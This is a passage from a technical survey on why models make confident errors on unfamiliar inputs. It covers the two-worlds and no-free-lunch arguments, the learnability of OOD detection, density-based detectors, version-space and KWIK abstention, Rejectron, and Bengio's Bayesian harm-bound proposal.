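Abe and colleagues also conclude that an ensemble's members should not be treated as true samples from a posterior. In a case they could compute exactly, a Bayesian model's variance stayed higher away from the data even after they accounted for noise in the answers, and the ensembles lacked this extra variance. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that ensembles do perform exact Bayesian averaging, if the data also determine the prior. Even then, the averaging does not protect against shared errors, because a prior chosen to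 suit the training data may keep no rival explanation that would matter elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning's model with only two rules showed how confident correct Bayesian inference can be without such an explanation.

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve performance on both familiar and shifted data, since a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train. They advise choosing between an ensemble and a single network based on the computing available for training and use, and they warn against assuming that an ensemble fixes its members' weaknesses under shift.

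## Why no model can avoid every confident error without assumptions

Several networks can make the same confident mistake when nothing in their training data contradicts it. A short argument shows that this problem applies to every learner, whatever its architecture. A learner can meet version D in all circumstances only if it is never confident about unfamiliar inputs.

### Two worlds that fit the same data

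*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with handwritten digits. In the training pictures, every 0 has a red background and the label 0, and every 1 has a blue background and the label 1. The classifier then meets a 0 on a blue background. The right label is 0 if the task is to tell digits apart, but 1 if the task is to tell colours apart. The training data are the same either way, so the classifier can't learn from them which task is the real one.

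The general argument has four steps.

1. A learner sees a finite set of labelled examples.
2. For any input x outside that set, two possible worlds agree on all the examples but give x different labels.
3. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answer at x.
4. That answer matches at most one of the two labels, so if it is confident, it is a confident error in at least one world.

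Randomness in training doesn't help. If a learner gives x a confident answer with probability q, its chances of a confident error in the two worlds add up to at least q. The chance is therefore at least q/2 in one of them.

Step 2 applies to new photographs of cats as well as to photospheres. For familiar inputs, we can assume that new pictures come from the same distribution as a labelled test set. The error rate on the test set then indicates the error rate on the new pictures, although it doesn't guarantee that the model is right about any single picture. Nobody has such a test set for every kind of unfamiliar input. Unlabelled pictures don't help either, because the two worlds can contain exactly the same pictures and differ only in the labels.

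### Induction and no free lunch

The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has always nourished us, and he asked what justifies believing that it will do so tomorrow. Logic can't justify this belief, because a world in which bread stops nourishing people involves no contradiction. Experience can't either, because any argument from past experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought that people form such beliefs by habit, and he did not advise them to stop. The two-worlds argument likewise rules out a guarantee, but a learner's predictions may still usually be right.

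David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) contains the best-known "no free lunch" theorem for learning. All learners have the same expected error rate outside their training sets when that rate is averaged, with equal weight, over every possible labelling of the inputs. With two classes and three unseen inputs, for example, there are eight possible labellings. Whatever a learner predicts, one labelling makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right and one makes none right, so the average is 1.5 right out of 3.

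A learner that made these predictions with 0.9 confidence would be right half the time, so the only calibrated confidence is 0.5. The learner's average cross-entropy would be 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it gave both outcomes equal probability.

But the theorem depends on the equal weights. With a thousand unseen inputs, almost all labellings look like coin flips, with no pattern for any learner to find. If the real world is more orderly than that, some learners can do better than others. The two-worlds argument doesn't depend on weights, but it shows only that a confident error is possible, not how likely it is.

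### Excluding worlds and weighing them

An assumption can exclude one of the two worlds. Ye and colleagues propose one for data from several settings, such as different hospitals. They consider features that distinguish the labels in every training setting, and assume that if such a feature hardly varies between the training settings, it will also hardly vary in new ones. In symbols,

V_all ≤ s(V_train)

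where V is the largest difference between a feature's distributions in two settings, for the same label, and s is a function that shrinks to zero as V_train does. In the example with coloured digits, the link between colour and label never changes during training, so V_train is 0 for colour. If the colours swap in a new setting, V_all is 1, the largest possible value. Since s(0) must be 0, the assumption fails, and Ye and colleagues classify the problem as unlearnable.

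An architecture can also build in an assumption. A network that first converts every picture to greyscale can't use the colours, so it will probably label the blue-background picture 0. That is correct if the task is about digits, but a confident error if it is about colours. The symmetric network that Rocha and colleagues trained was accurate at unseen angles because the true function had that symmetry. Lipschitz-based bounds exclude worlds in the same way, and they fail when the assumed limit L is too low. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* that a definition of learning can allow training and test distributions to be unrelated, but the problem is solvable only if they are related.

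Another objection is that version D is too strict. It allows no confident errors, whereas a calibrated model is wrong in one out of ten answers that it gives with a confidence of 0.9. Suppose the task is about digits with probability 0.99 and about colours with probability 0.01. A confidence of 0.99 in the label 0 is then exactly right, even though that answer will sometimes be a confident error. With the rewards that Kang and colleagues used (1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 0.8.

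For most purposes this is a more sensible aim than version D, but it requires a probability for each world. If both worlds fit the training data equally well, their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior, so we can't use the training data to check the model's calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

### When a model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs

None of ImageNet's labels is right for the photosphere, so a classifier could avoid a confident error just by recognising that the picture is unfamiliar. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a learner can do this after seeing only familiar examples. They extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

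In their setup, an unknown share α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar. The learner has to classify the familiar inputs and put all the unfamiliar ones in one extra class. It chooses from a hypothesis class H, the set of rules it is able to consider. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm satisfies

expected error after n examples − lowest error of any rule in H ≤ ε(n)

for every combination of familiar distribution, unfamiliar distribution and α that might occur. The limit ε(n) must be the same for all of them and shrink to zero as n grows.

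If any combination might occur, Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable, except in the trivial case where all the rules in H agree on which inputs are familiar. The difficulty comes from overlap between the two distributions. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them, and the learner handles all other inputs correctly. It can accept everything in this region as familiar or reject everything in it:

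| Share of unfamiliar inputs (α) | Error if it accepts | Error if it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The better choice depends on α, and familiar examples contain no information about α, however many there are. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the learner knows α in advance.

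Separating the distributions isn't enough either. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even if no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar, and the learner may use any rule, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If half are unfamiliar, that is 25%. This is because, much as in the two-worlds argument, an input missing from the training set may be unfamiliar, or familiar but not yet seen, and the data can fit both possibilities.

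Their proof also refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if H contains a perfect rule and is simple enough for ordinary learning. The counterexample uses very simple rules, each of which accepts all but one number between 0 and 1.

Detection can be learned under further assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough ReLU network can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the CIFAR-10 format allows about 10^7,398 of them. A lookup table that accepts only its training examples would also learn detection in this sense, once it had seen nearly every familiar picture that exists.

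If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, H contains a rule that is nearly the best available both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them.

A more useful assumption is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. But it may need a great many examples. If familiar inputs fill a region with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the region takes at least 5 examples for a line, 32 for a square and about 4 billion for a ten-dimensional cube. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures,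 which reduces the number of examples needed, but nobody knows τ for them.

Detecting near OOD inputs requires a different assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable without a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if the density of familiar inputs changes no faster than a known limit. Since this density is zero wherever unfamiliar inputs occur, few familiar inputs can lie right next to them. The learner can therefore reject regions where familiar inputs are rare and wrongly reject few familiar inputs.

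Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detection algorithm will work everywhere, and they say it is an open question whether near OOD detection is feasible. In both theories, the assumptions that make detection possible are mostly about the data, so no choice of architecture can make them true.

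### Why density models do not settle the question

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to model how common each input is among familiar ones and flag those with a low density, but this can fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 pictures gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. Aldomà and colleagues describe later work that found such models tend to give simpler images higher densities, whatever the images show.

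Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) that even a model with exactly the right density wouldn't necessarily fix this problem, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

A set of paper squares has side lengths x between 0 and 1, with density 1.5√x. We can also describe the same squares by their areas, x². Switching from side length to area divides the density by 2x, the rate at which area grows with side length.

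| Side | Density by side length | Density by area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.30 | 3.75 |
| 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.94 |

The larger square has four times the density of the smaller one when squares are described by side length, but only a quarter of its density when they are described by area. A detector that flags low densities would therefore rate a different square as more unusual in each case, although the squares are the same and both densities are perfectly accurate. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based methods need explicit prior knowledge about what should count as unusual.

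Li and colleagues give another reason why density is insufficient. The chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

density among unfamiliar inputs / density among familiar inputs

which doesn't change with the coordinates, since both densities change by the same factor. A model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −3 and 3 as equally suspicious, though −3 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC works out at 85.5%. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data terribly, but it ranks larger numbers as more suspicious and reaches 92.1%. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same model would score only 7.9%.

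Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice. They fitted Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a much cruder one. As they did this, the model fit familiar data less well but got steadily better at detecting pictures of new classes. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It was reasonably good at detecting unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-ups of textures.

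The right level of detail depends on what the user wants to detect. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed, so a model of breeds would flag every dog as suspicious. A user who wants to detect other animals should model only the two species, but the data alone don't determine that choice.

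Aldomà and colleagues still defend modelling the inputs, because a prediction alone doesn't show whether the input made sense to ask about. They cite networks that learn densities and labels together and become better calibrated. They concede that if you multiply an input's density by a label's probability, as in their ensemble test, you can't tell whether a low result comes from a strange input or an uncertain label.

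### Unsure, distant or unfamiliar

Most detectors use a classifier's uncertainty or its features instead of a density. Uncertainty measures how unsure the classifier is about the label, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Li and colleagues argue that neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A small network was trained to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested on pictures of dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups. In another test, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. That task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and a detector based on feature distance distinguished dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better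 than guessing.

Errors in the other direction are also common. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label to choose even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with pictures of new classes, uncertainty separated them with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar pictures, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

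Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data helped only partly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new kinds of picture, though not handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on familiar pictures, and by more than 10% on altered pictures of the original classes. The loss on familiar pictures probably depends on the training details, since ProoD also used outlier exposure and lost almost no accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures.

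Their argument against Bayesian methods seems weaker. They say that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights, so epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They saw this in their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew. But the posterior shrinks only in directions that the data determine. The data don't determine Young's hidden coin or the weights on always-black border pixels that Izmailov and colleagues studied.

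Some of the disagreement is about what a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025) defines detection as finding new classes and treats altered examples of known classes as familiar, because the classifier should be able to label them. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a second dataset, as familiar. That may be the right decision under *COOkeD*'s definition, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. Labelling dogs as trucks, as one network did, is an error under either definition.

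The best reply to Li and colleagues is that few current systems learn from cars and trucks alone. A network already trained on varied pictures has features for many things outside its final list of classes, which would explain why the pre-trained network that Pearce and colleagues tested had almost no feature overlap. Li and colleagues agree that broad pre-training reduces the problem. In their tests of 54 networks, those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, were much better at detecting new classes than other networks of similar accuracy. However, the test pictures also came from ImageNet-21K, so those networks' pre-training data had included the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

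Larger networks also did better, but progress was slow. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the pictures of new classes, and a far larger network pre-trained on internet-scale data accepted 56%. To find out how many of these errors a better detector could prevent, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the large network's features, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might have reduced it. Existing detectors, which aren't given the unfamiliar pictures in advance, did considerably worse.

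## Abstaining where the surviving hypotheses disagree

The two-worlds argument applies to a learner that has to allow for both worlds. But if we know in advance which rules are possible, the learner can check whether all the possible rules that fit the training data give the same answer for a new input, and abstain if they don't. This is probably the strongest positive proposal for avoiding confident errors, because its guarantee is about whether the answers are right, as version D requires.

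### The rules that survive the data

Suppose a learner labels numbers, and every rule in its hypothesis class is a threshold that gives numbers below some cut-off the label 0 and all others the label 1. In the training data, 2 has the label 0 and 5 has the label 1. Any cut-off above 2 and no higher than 5 fits these data. The surviving rules form the version space, the set of all rules in the class that agree with every training example.

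At 100, every surviving threshold gives the label 1, so the learner answers 1. At 3, a threshold of 2.5 gives 1 and a threshold of 4 gives 0, so the learner abstains. It therefore answers for a number 95 away from the nearest example and abstains for a number 1 away, which is the reverse of what a distance-aware model would do.

If the true rule is in the class and the training labels are correct, the data can never eliminate the true rule. So when all the surviving rules agree on an answer, that answer is correct. The learner therefore meets version D exactly, however far the input is from the training data.

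But suppose the true rule is an interval, with the label 1 for numbers from 4 to 10 and 0 for all others. This rule also fits both examples. The learner still answers 1 at 100, which is now a confident error, and nothing in the data could have warned it. A class that contains all intervals would have prevented the error, at a price:

| Hypothesis class | At 1 | At 3 | At 6 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
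| Thresholds | 0 | abstains | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 0 | abstains | abstains | abstains |
| All possible rules | abstains | abstains | abstains | abstains |

The guarantee is exact only if the class contains the correct hypothesis, and a larger class means the model answers fewer inputs. Rocha and colleagues point out that a neural network with more weights than training examples has infinitely many weight settings that fit the data perfectly and disagree everywhere else. If all of them had to agree, the network could answer almost nothing. A deep ensemble does answer because it uses only a few of these settings, but those few may share a mistake.

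### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a formal model of learning, known as KWIK. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it gets to see the output, possibly with noise. It has to meet two requirements:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the true output.
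- The number of times it answers "I don't know" never exceeds a limit B(ε, δ) that holds for any sequence of inputs.

The second requirement excludes a learner that always abstains. For a finite class H and labels without noise, the version-space method satisfies both requirements. The learner abstains only when at least two surviving rules disagree, so the label that follows eliminates at least one of them. The learner can therefore abstain at most |H| − 1 times.

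In one of the paper's examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible guest lists, and an owner who only memorised outcomes might have to abstain on all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so the version-space method abstains at most 89 times.

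This approach can also work with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three known numbers, with unknown weights. If a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1, subtraction shows that a road described by (0, 1, 1) costs 2. These observations don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the learner abstains. Ordinary regression might produce the weights (1, 1, 1), which fit both observations, and predict a cost of 1. In the paper's example, the true weights are (1, 2, 0), so the cost is 0. With d weights and no noise, a KWIK learner needs to abstain at most d times.

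The learner has to abstain more often when observations are noisy. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1, with 95% probability, it abstains for 185 tosses. For a weighted sum with noisy observations, the paper's best limit on the number of abstentions grows roughly as d³/ε⁴.

A learner that must never be wrong may also have to abstain far more often than a guessing learner would be wrong. For example, suppose a rule is true only when all the conditions in some subset of n yes-or-no conditions hold. A learner that guesses "false" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for n = 40.

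For thresholds on the real line, the number of abstentions has no limit. After the labels at 2 and 5, an adversary can ask about 3.5, then about the middle of whichever gap remains, and so on forever. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, note that allowing mistakes doesn't solve this, because no learner has a finite worst-case number of mistakes on thresholds either.

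Li, Littman and Walsh left open what to do when the true rule is outside the class. Their learner detects this if no rule survives. But it receives the correct output only after it abstains, so a threshold learner that wrongly answered 1 at 100 would never be corrected.

### Using the test inputs to answer more

Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that requiring strict agreement can make a learner abstain on every new input, even when the inputs are familiar. Suppose each rule assigns the label 1 to numbers inside an interval and 0 to the rest, and all 1,000 training numbers have the label 0. A tiny interval could contain any new number and still miss all the training numbers, so the learner always abstains. Yet an interval that 1,000 examples missed probably contains few of the new numbers that come from the same source.

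Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs and tolerating a few errors. In the interval example, the learner rejects all test inputs in any gap between neighbouring training numbers that holds more than k of them, and answers 0 everywhere else. The true interval contains no training number, so it fits inside a single gap and the learner makes at most k errors. If the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, few gaps will hold more than k test inputs and the learner will reject few inputs.

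Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class:

1. Train a classifier h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining test inputs, and stop when no such rival exists.

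The true rule agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would have continued. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so the search takes at most 1/ε rounds.

Write P for the distribution of the training inputs and Q for that of the test inputs. With n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, the theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

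errors on Q ≤ 2ε\* and rejections on P ≤ ε\*, where ε\* = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. For intervals and δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee at most 26% errors and at most 13% rejections. With a million of each, these bounds fall to 3.1% and 1.5%.

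The theorem limits rejections on familiar inputs because no learner can guarantee few rejections on arbitrary inputs. On the test inputs, the rejection rate is at most the rate on P plus the statistical distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a million examples and a batch in which one input in ten is of a new kind, the learner rejects at most about 11.5% of the batch. If every test input is of a new kind, it may reject them all.

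This guarantee is weaker than version D because it limits only the share of errors in a batch, not errors on any single input. The learner also needs the whole batch in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this is necessary because an adversary who finds one input that h gets wrong can fill the whole test set with copies of it. Each copy may look normal on its own, so the learner can detect the problem only by seeing the copies together.

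The true rule must again be in the class, and it must apply to both the training and test data. If the best rule in the class errs on a small share η of both, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of √η. For η = 1%, that is about 10%.

Kalai and Kanade get better numbers by charging a fixed price for each abstention. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs α. Their method chooses which test inputs to skip so that the total cost is as low as possible under the worst rule in the version space. On average,

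cost per input ≤ α × (statistical distance) + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

For intervals, with 10,000 examples, α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.1, the average loss is at most 0.016, so the model errs on at most 1.6% of inputs and abstains on at most 16%. Part of the improvement comes from dropping the separate limit on rejecting familiar inputs.

Blanchard and colleagues study inputs that arrive one at a time, where an adversary can insert any number of strange ones. Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on the ordinary ones. The learner sees the right label each time. If it also knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then on a million inputs with thresholds, a very simple class, it can make at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions that count. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary has to plan its inputs in advance, the best balance is on the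 order of 1,000 of each. For some classes, no learner can do substantially better.

### The cost of looking for a rival

All these methods must check whether a rival rule exists. Listing the rules works for 90 pairs of customers but not for a realistic class. Rejectron instead relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled data, including the artificial labels that step 2 needs. Kalai and Kanade note that this task is NP-hard for many simple classes, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers can substitute ordinary neural network training, but it may miss a rival, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

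In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) give an algorithm that needs only an easier subroutine, a learner that puts avoiding one kind of error, such as false alarms, ahead of almost everything else. They also prove that no easier subroutine would be enough. An efficient method with these guarantees for rules that require several conditions to hold at once, which are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, would also solve a well-known open problem in learning theory. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an efficient method for accepting or refusing a whole test set can be converted into one that rejects single inputs, so making the cruder decision does not avoid the computational difficulty.

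### Weighing theories by how plausible they are

Data about the world are noisy, so they rarely rule a theory out completely. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio therefore replaces the version space with a Bayesian posterior. His proposed AI would consider theories of any form, such as computer programs, and give shorter ones a higher prior probability. Before acting, it would look for a plausible theory under which the action causes serious harm, and reject the action if it found one.

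Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A vote could go against that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk can't be lower than the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. It then takes the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as the upper limit on the risk. An invented example with three theories, before and after more data arrive:

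| Theory | Predicted harm | Posterior before | Product before | Posterior after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.65 | 0.0065 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Before the new data, the limit is 0.90, although the average prediction is 0.11. After the data, theory B has the largest product and the limit falls to 0.05. If theory C is true, the limit of 0.05 is wrong.

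Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop if the examples are independent and the list of theories includes the true one with a nonzero prior probability. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory, and after enough examples the limit always holds, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed. A second version allows examples that depend on each other, but its limits hold only with a chosen probability, and choosing a higher probability generally makes them looser.

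The theorem for independent examples also assumes that no two theories give the same probabilities to all possible observations, which excludes pairs like the one in the two-worlds argument. Suppose two theories agree on everything the AI can observe but differ about an action nobody has tried. The simpler one has a prior of 0.99 and predicts harm with probability 0.01. The other has a prior of 0.01 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. Their products are 0.0099 and 0.009, so the limit is 0.01, and more data won't change it. A stricter rule that rejected an action if any surviving theory predicted harm would be safe here, but with unrestricted theories it might reject nearly everything.

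No computer could come close to calculating an exact posterior over all programs, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate it. He considers missing theories the most serious danger. If the network gives the true theory almost no probability, it can be confidently wrong about harm, and drawing more samples from the same network won't reveal the gap. His remedies include searching more widely for theories and making sure the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. He also argues that larger networks and longer training can reduce the approximation error without new data. But each decision would still depend on the trained network, and the theorem doesn't cover that network's errors on unfamiliar questions.

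The idea has grown into a research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a full design, with one part that proposes theories and another that answers questions by averaging over them. In July, LawZero (2026), the research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, announced that the chipmaker Nvidia was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero has also published a formal safety case, but it covers a different risk, that an AI might pursue goals nobody gave it. The system is still in development, and a safety theorem for ideal posteriors isn't evidence about how well the trained components will approximate them.

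### A law that covers distant inputs

Rocha and colleagues conclude from the link between abstention and the hypothesis class that a model generalises beyond its training data only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Whether the data determine an answer then depends on the hypothesis class, so no uncertainty score added to a fitted network can reliably identify which answers are determined. They present this as a criterion that explains many known successes and failures, and say it isn't a theorem.

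The main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²), which forms circular ripples that get narrower with distance from the centre. The 1,200 training points were at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre, and the test points were at distances of 2.2 to 4. A search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations recovered the exact function, with practically zero error on the training data.

The sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, and the training data cover values of x² + y² from 1 to 4.84. Rocha and colleagues call a query "determined" if shifting its x² + y² by a whole number of periods brings it into that range. At a distance of 3, x² + y² is 9, which has the same sine as 2.72, so the query is determined. At a distance of 2.4, x² + y² is 5.76, and no such shift brings it into the range. The determined queries lie in two rings, at distances of about 2.70 to 3.34 and 3.68 to 4, and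 make up 56.3% of all queries.

They compared the two groups of queries using the distance to the nearest training point and the disagreement within an ensemble of six networks.

| | Determined queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to training data | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble error | 4.43 | 4.21 |
| Error of the recovered formula | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | not reported |

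Distance from the data and ensemble disagreement both ranked the groups backwards. A randomly chosen determined query was farther from the data than one from the other group 69% of the time, and caused more disagreement 67% of the time. A system that abstained on distant inputs would have skipped many queries that the formula answered perfectly. The ensemble was also badly wrong everywhere, with errors above 4 on a function whose values stay between −1 and 1, and its disagreement was far too small to indicate errors of that size.

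The backward ranking depends partly on where the rings fall, and a different range of test points might have reversed it. More generally, distance carries no information about a repeating law. But the data alone didn't show that the law repeats, because the training points cover only 61% of one period. The repetition came from the sine in the set of operations. A function that follows the same ripples up to a distance of 2.2 and is flat beyond it would fit the data just as well. If that function were the true law, the formula's answers at a distance of 3 would be confident errors.

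Building the right function, sine, into a network's architecture wasn't enough to make it accurate at unseen distances. Networks with sine activations fitted the training data much better than a ReLU network did, but their errors at unseen distances were still 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. One of the best-fitting sine networks was among the worst at unseen distances. The difference is that the search selected a single formula, while the networks combined many sine waves until the result fitted.

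### When the class lacks the right rule

Rocha and colleagues then removed sine from the set of operations and ran the search again. The class no longer contained the true rule, and the search returned a wrong one without any warning.

They had a test for whether a winning formula stands out from its rivals. It gives each formula a score,

score = n × log(mean squared error) + k × log n

where n is the number of training points and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A winner passes if it leads by more than 2 × log(|H| − 1), which was 27 nats here and implies a class of several hundred thousand formulas. A smaller lead would leave it with less than half of the posterior probability if all formulas started out equally likely.

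The wrong formula passed the test easily, with a lead of 64 nats. Small differences add up over 1,200 points, so an error 4% lower than a rival's is worth 49 nats. The test showed that the formula was better than its rivals, but it and its rivals were all wrong. A Bayesian posterior can fail in the same way, as in D'Angelo and Henning's model with only two rules.

The poor fit was the only sign that the formula was wrong. Its mean squared error was 0.022, four orders of magnitude above the noise in the data. That was easy to see in this experiment, but in many real datasets a typical error of 0.15 could be mistaken for measurement noise. A wrong rule can also fit the data perfectly. When the true rule is an interval, the threshold still fits the labels at 2 and 5, so checking the fit would never reveal the error at 100.

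Someone therefore has to supply the right class of hypotheses. Rocha and colleagues reply that this is true of every method, because a neural network's architecture and training also favour some rules over others. An explicit list of operations at least lets people inspect and dispute the assumption. When a system that applies explicit rules abstains, it can also report which fact is missing so that a user can provide it.

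They acknowledge that such a system also abstains where a network's guess would have been right. Search methods also still miss a substantial fraction of known equations in benchmark tests, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

The approach suits some problems much better than others. Rocha and colleagues cite a study of visual puzzles that compared models that wrote and ran programs with models that predicted answers directly. Writing programs worked better for precise calculations and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual concepts. Recognising a cat in a photograph is a fuzzier task, and nobody has a class of rules for it that is known to contain the right one and is still small enough for the surviving rules to agree on a new picture.

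## Whether language models can be built to say they do not know

Methods that look for rival rules need a list of possible rules, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model might write about. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them on enormous collections of text that they often don't disclose, so outsiders can rarely check whether a question resembles anything in the training data.

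Even if they could check, they would learn little from the resemblance. A question about Albert Einstein's birthday looks almost the same as one about an obscure engineer's, but the training text may contain the first date thousands of times and the second never. Versions A and B of the claim also matter less here, because nobody can multiply a prompt by a growing number, and layer normalization, where a model uses it, bounds the logits anyway. Users mainly need version D, which concerns confident wrong answers.

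### Three kinds of confidence

An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence, its highest softmax probability. For a language model, "confidence" can mean the probability of the answer's tokens, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is.

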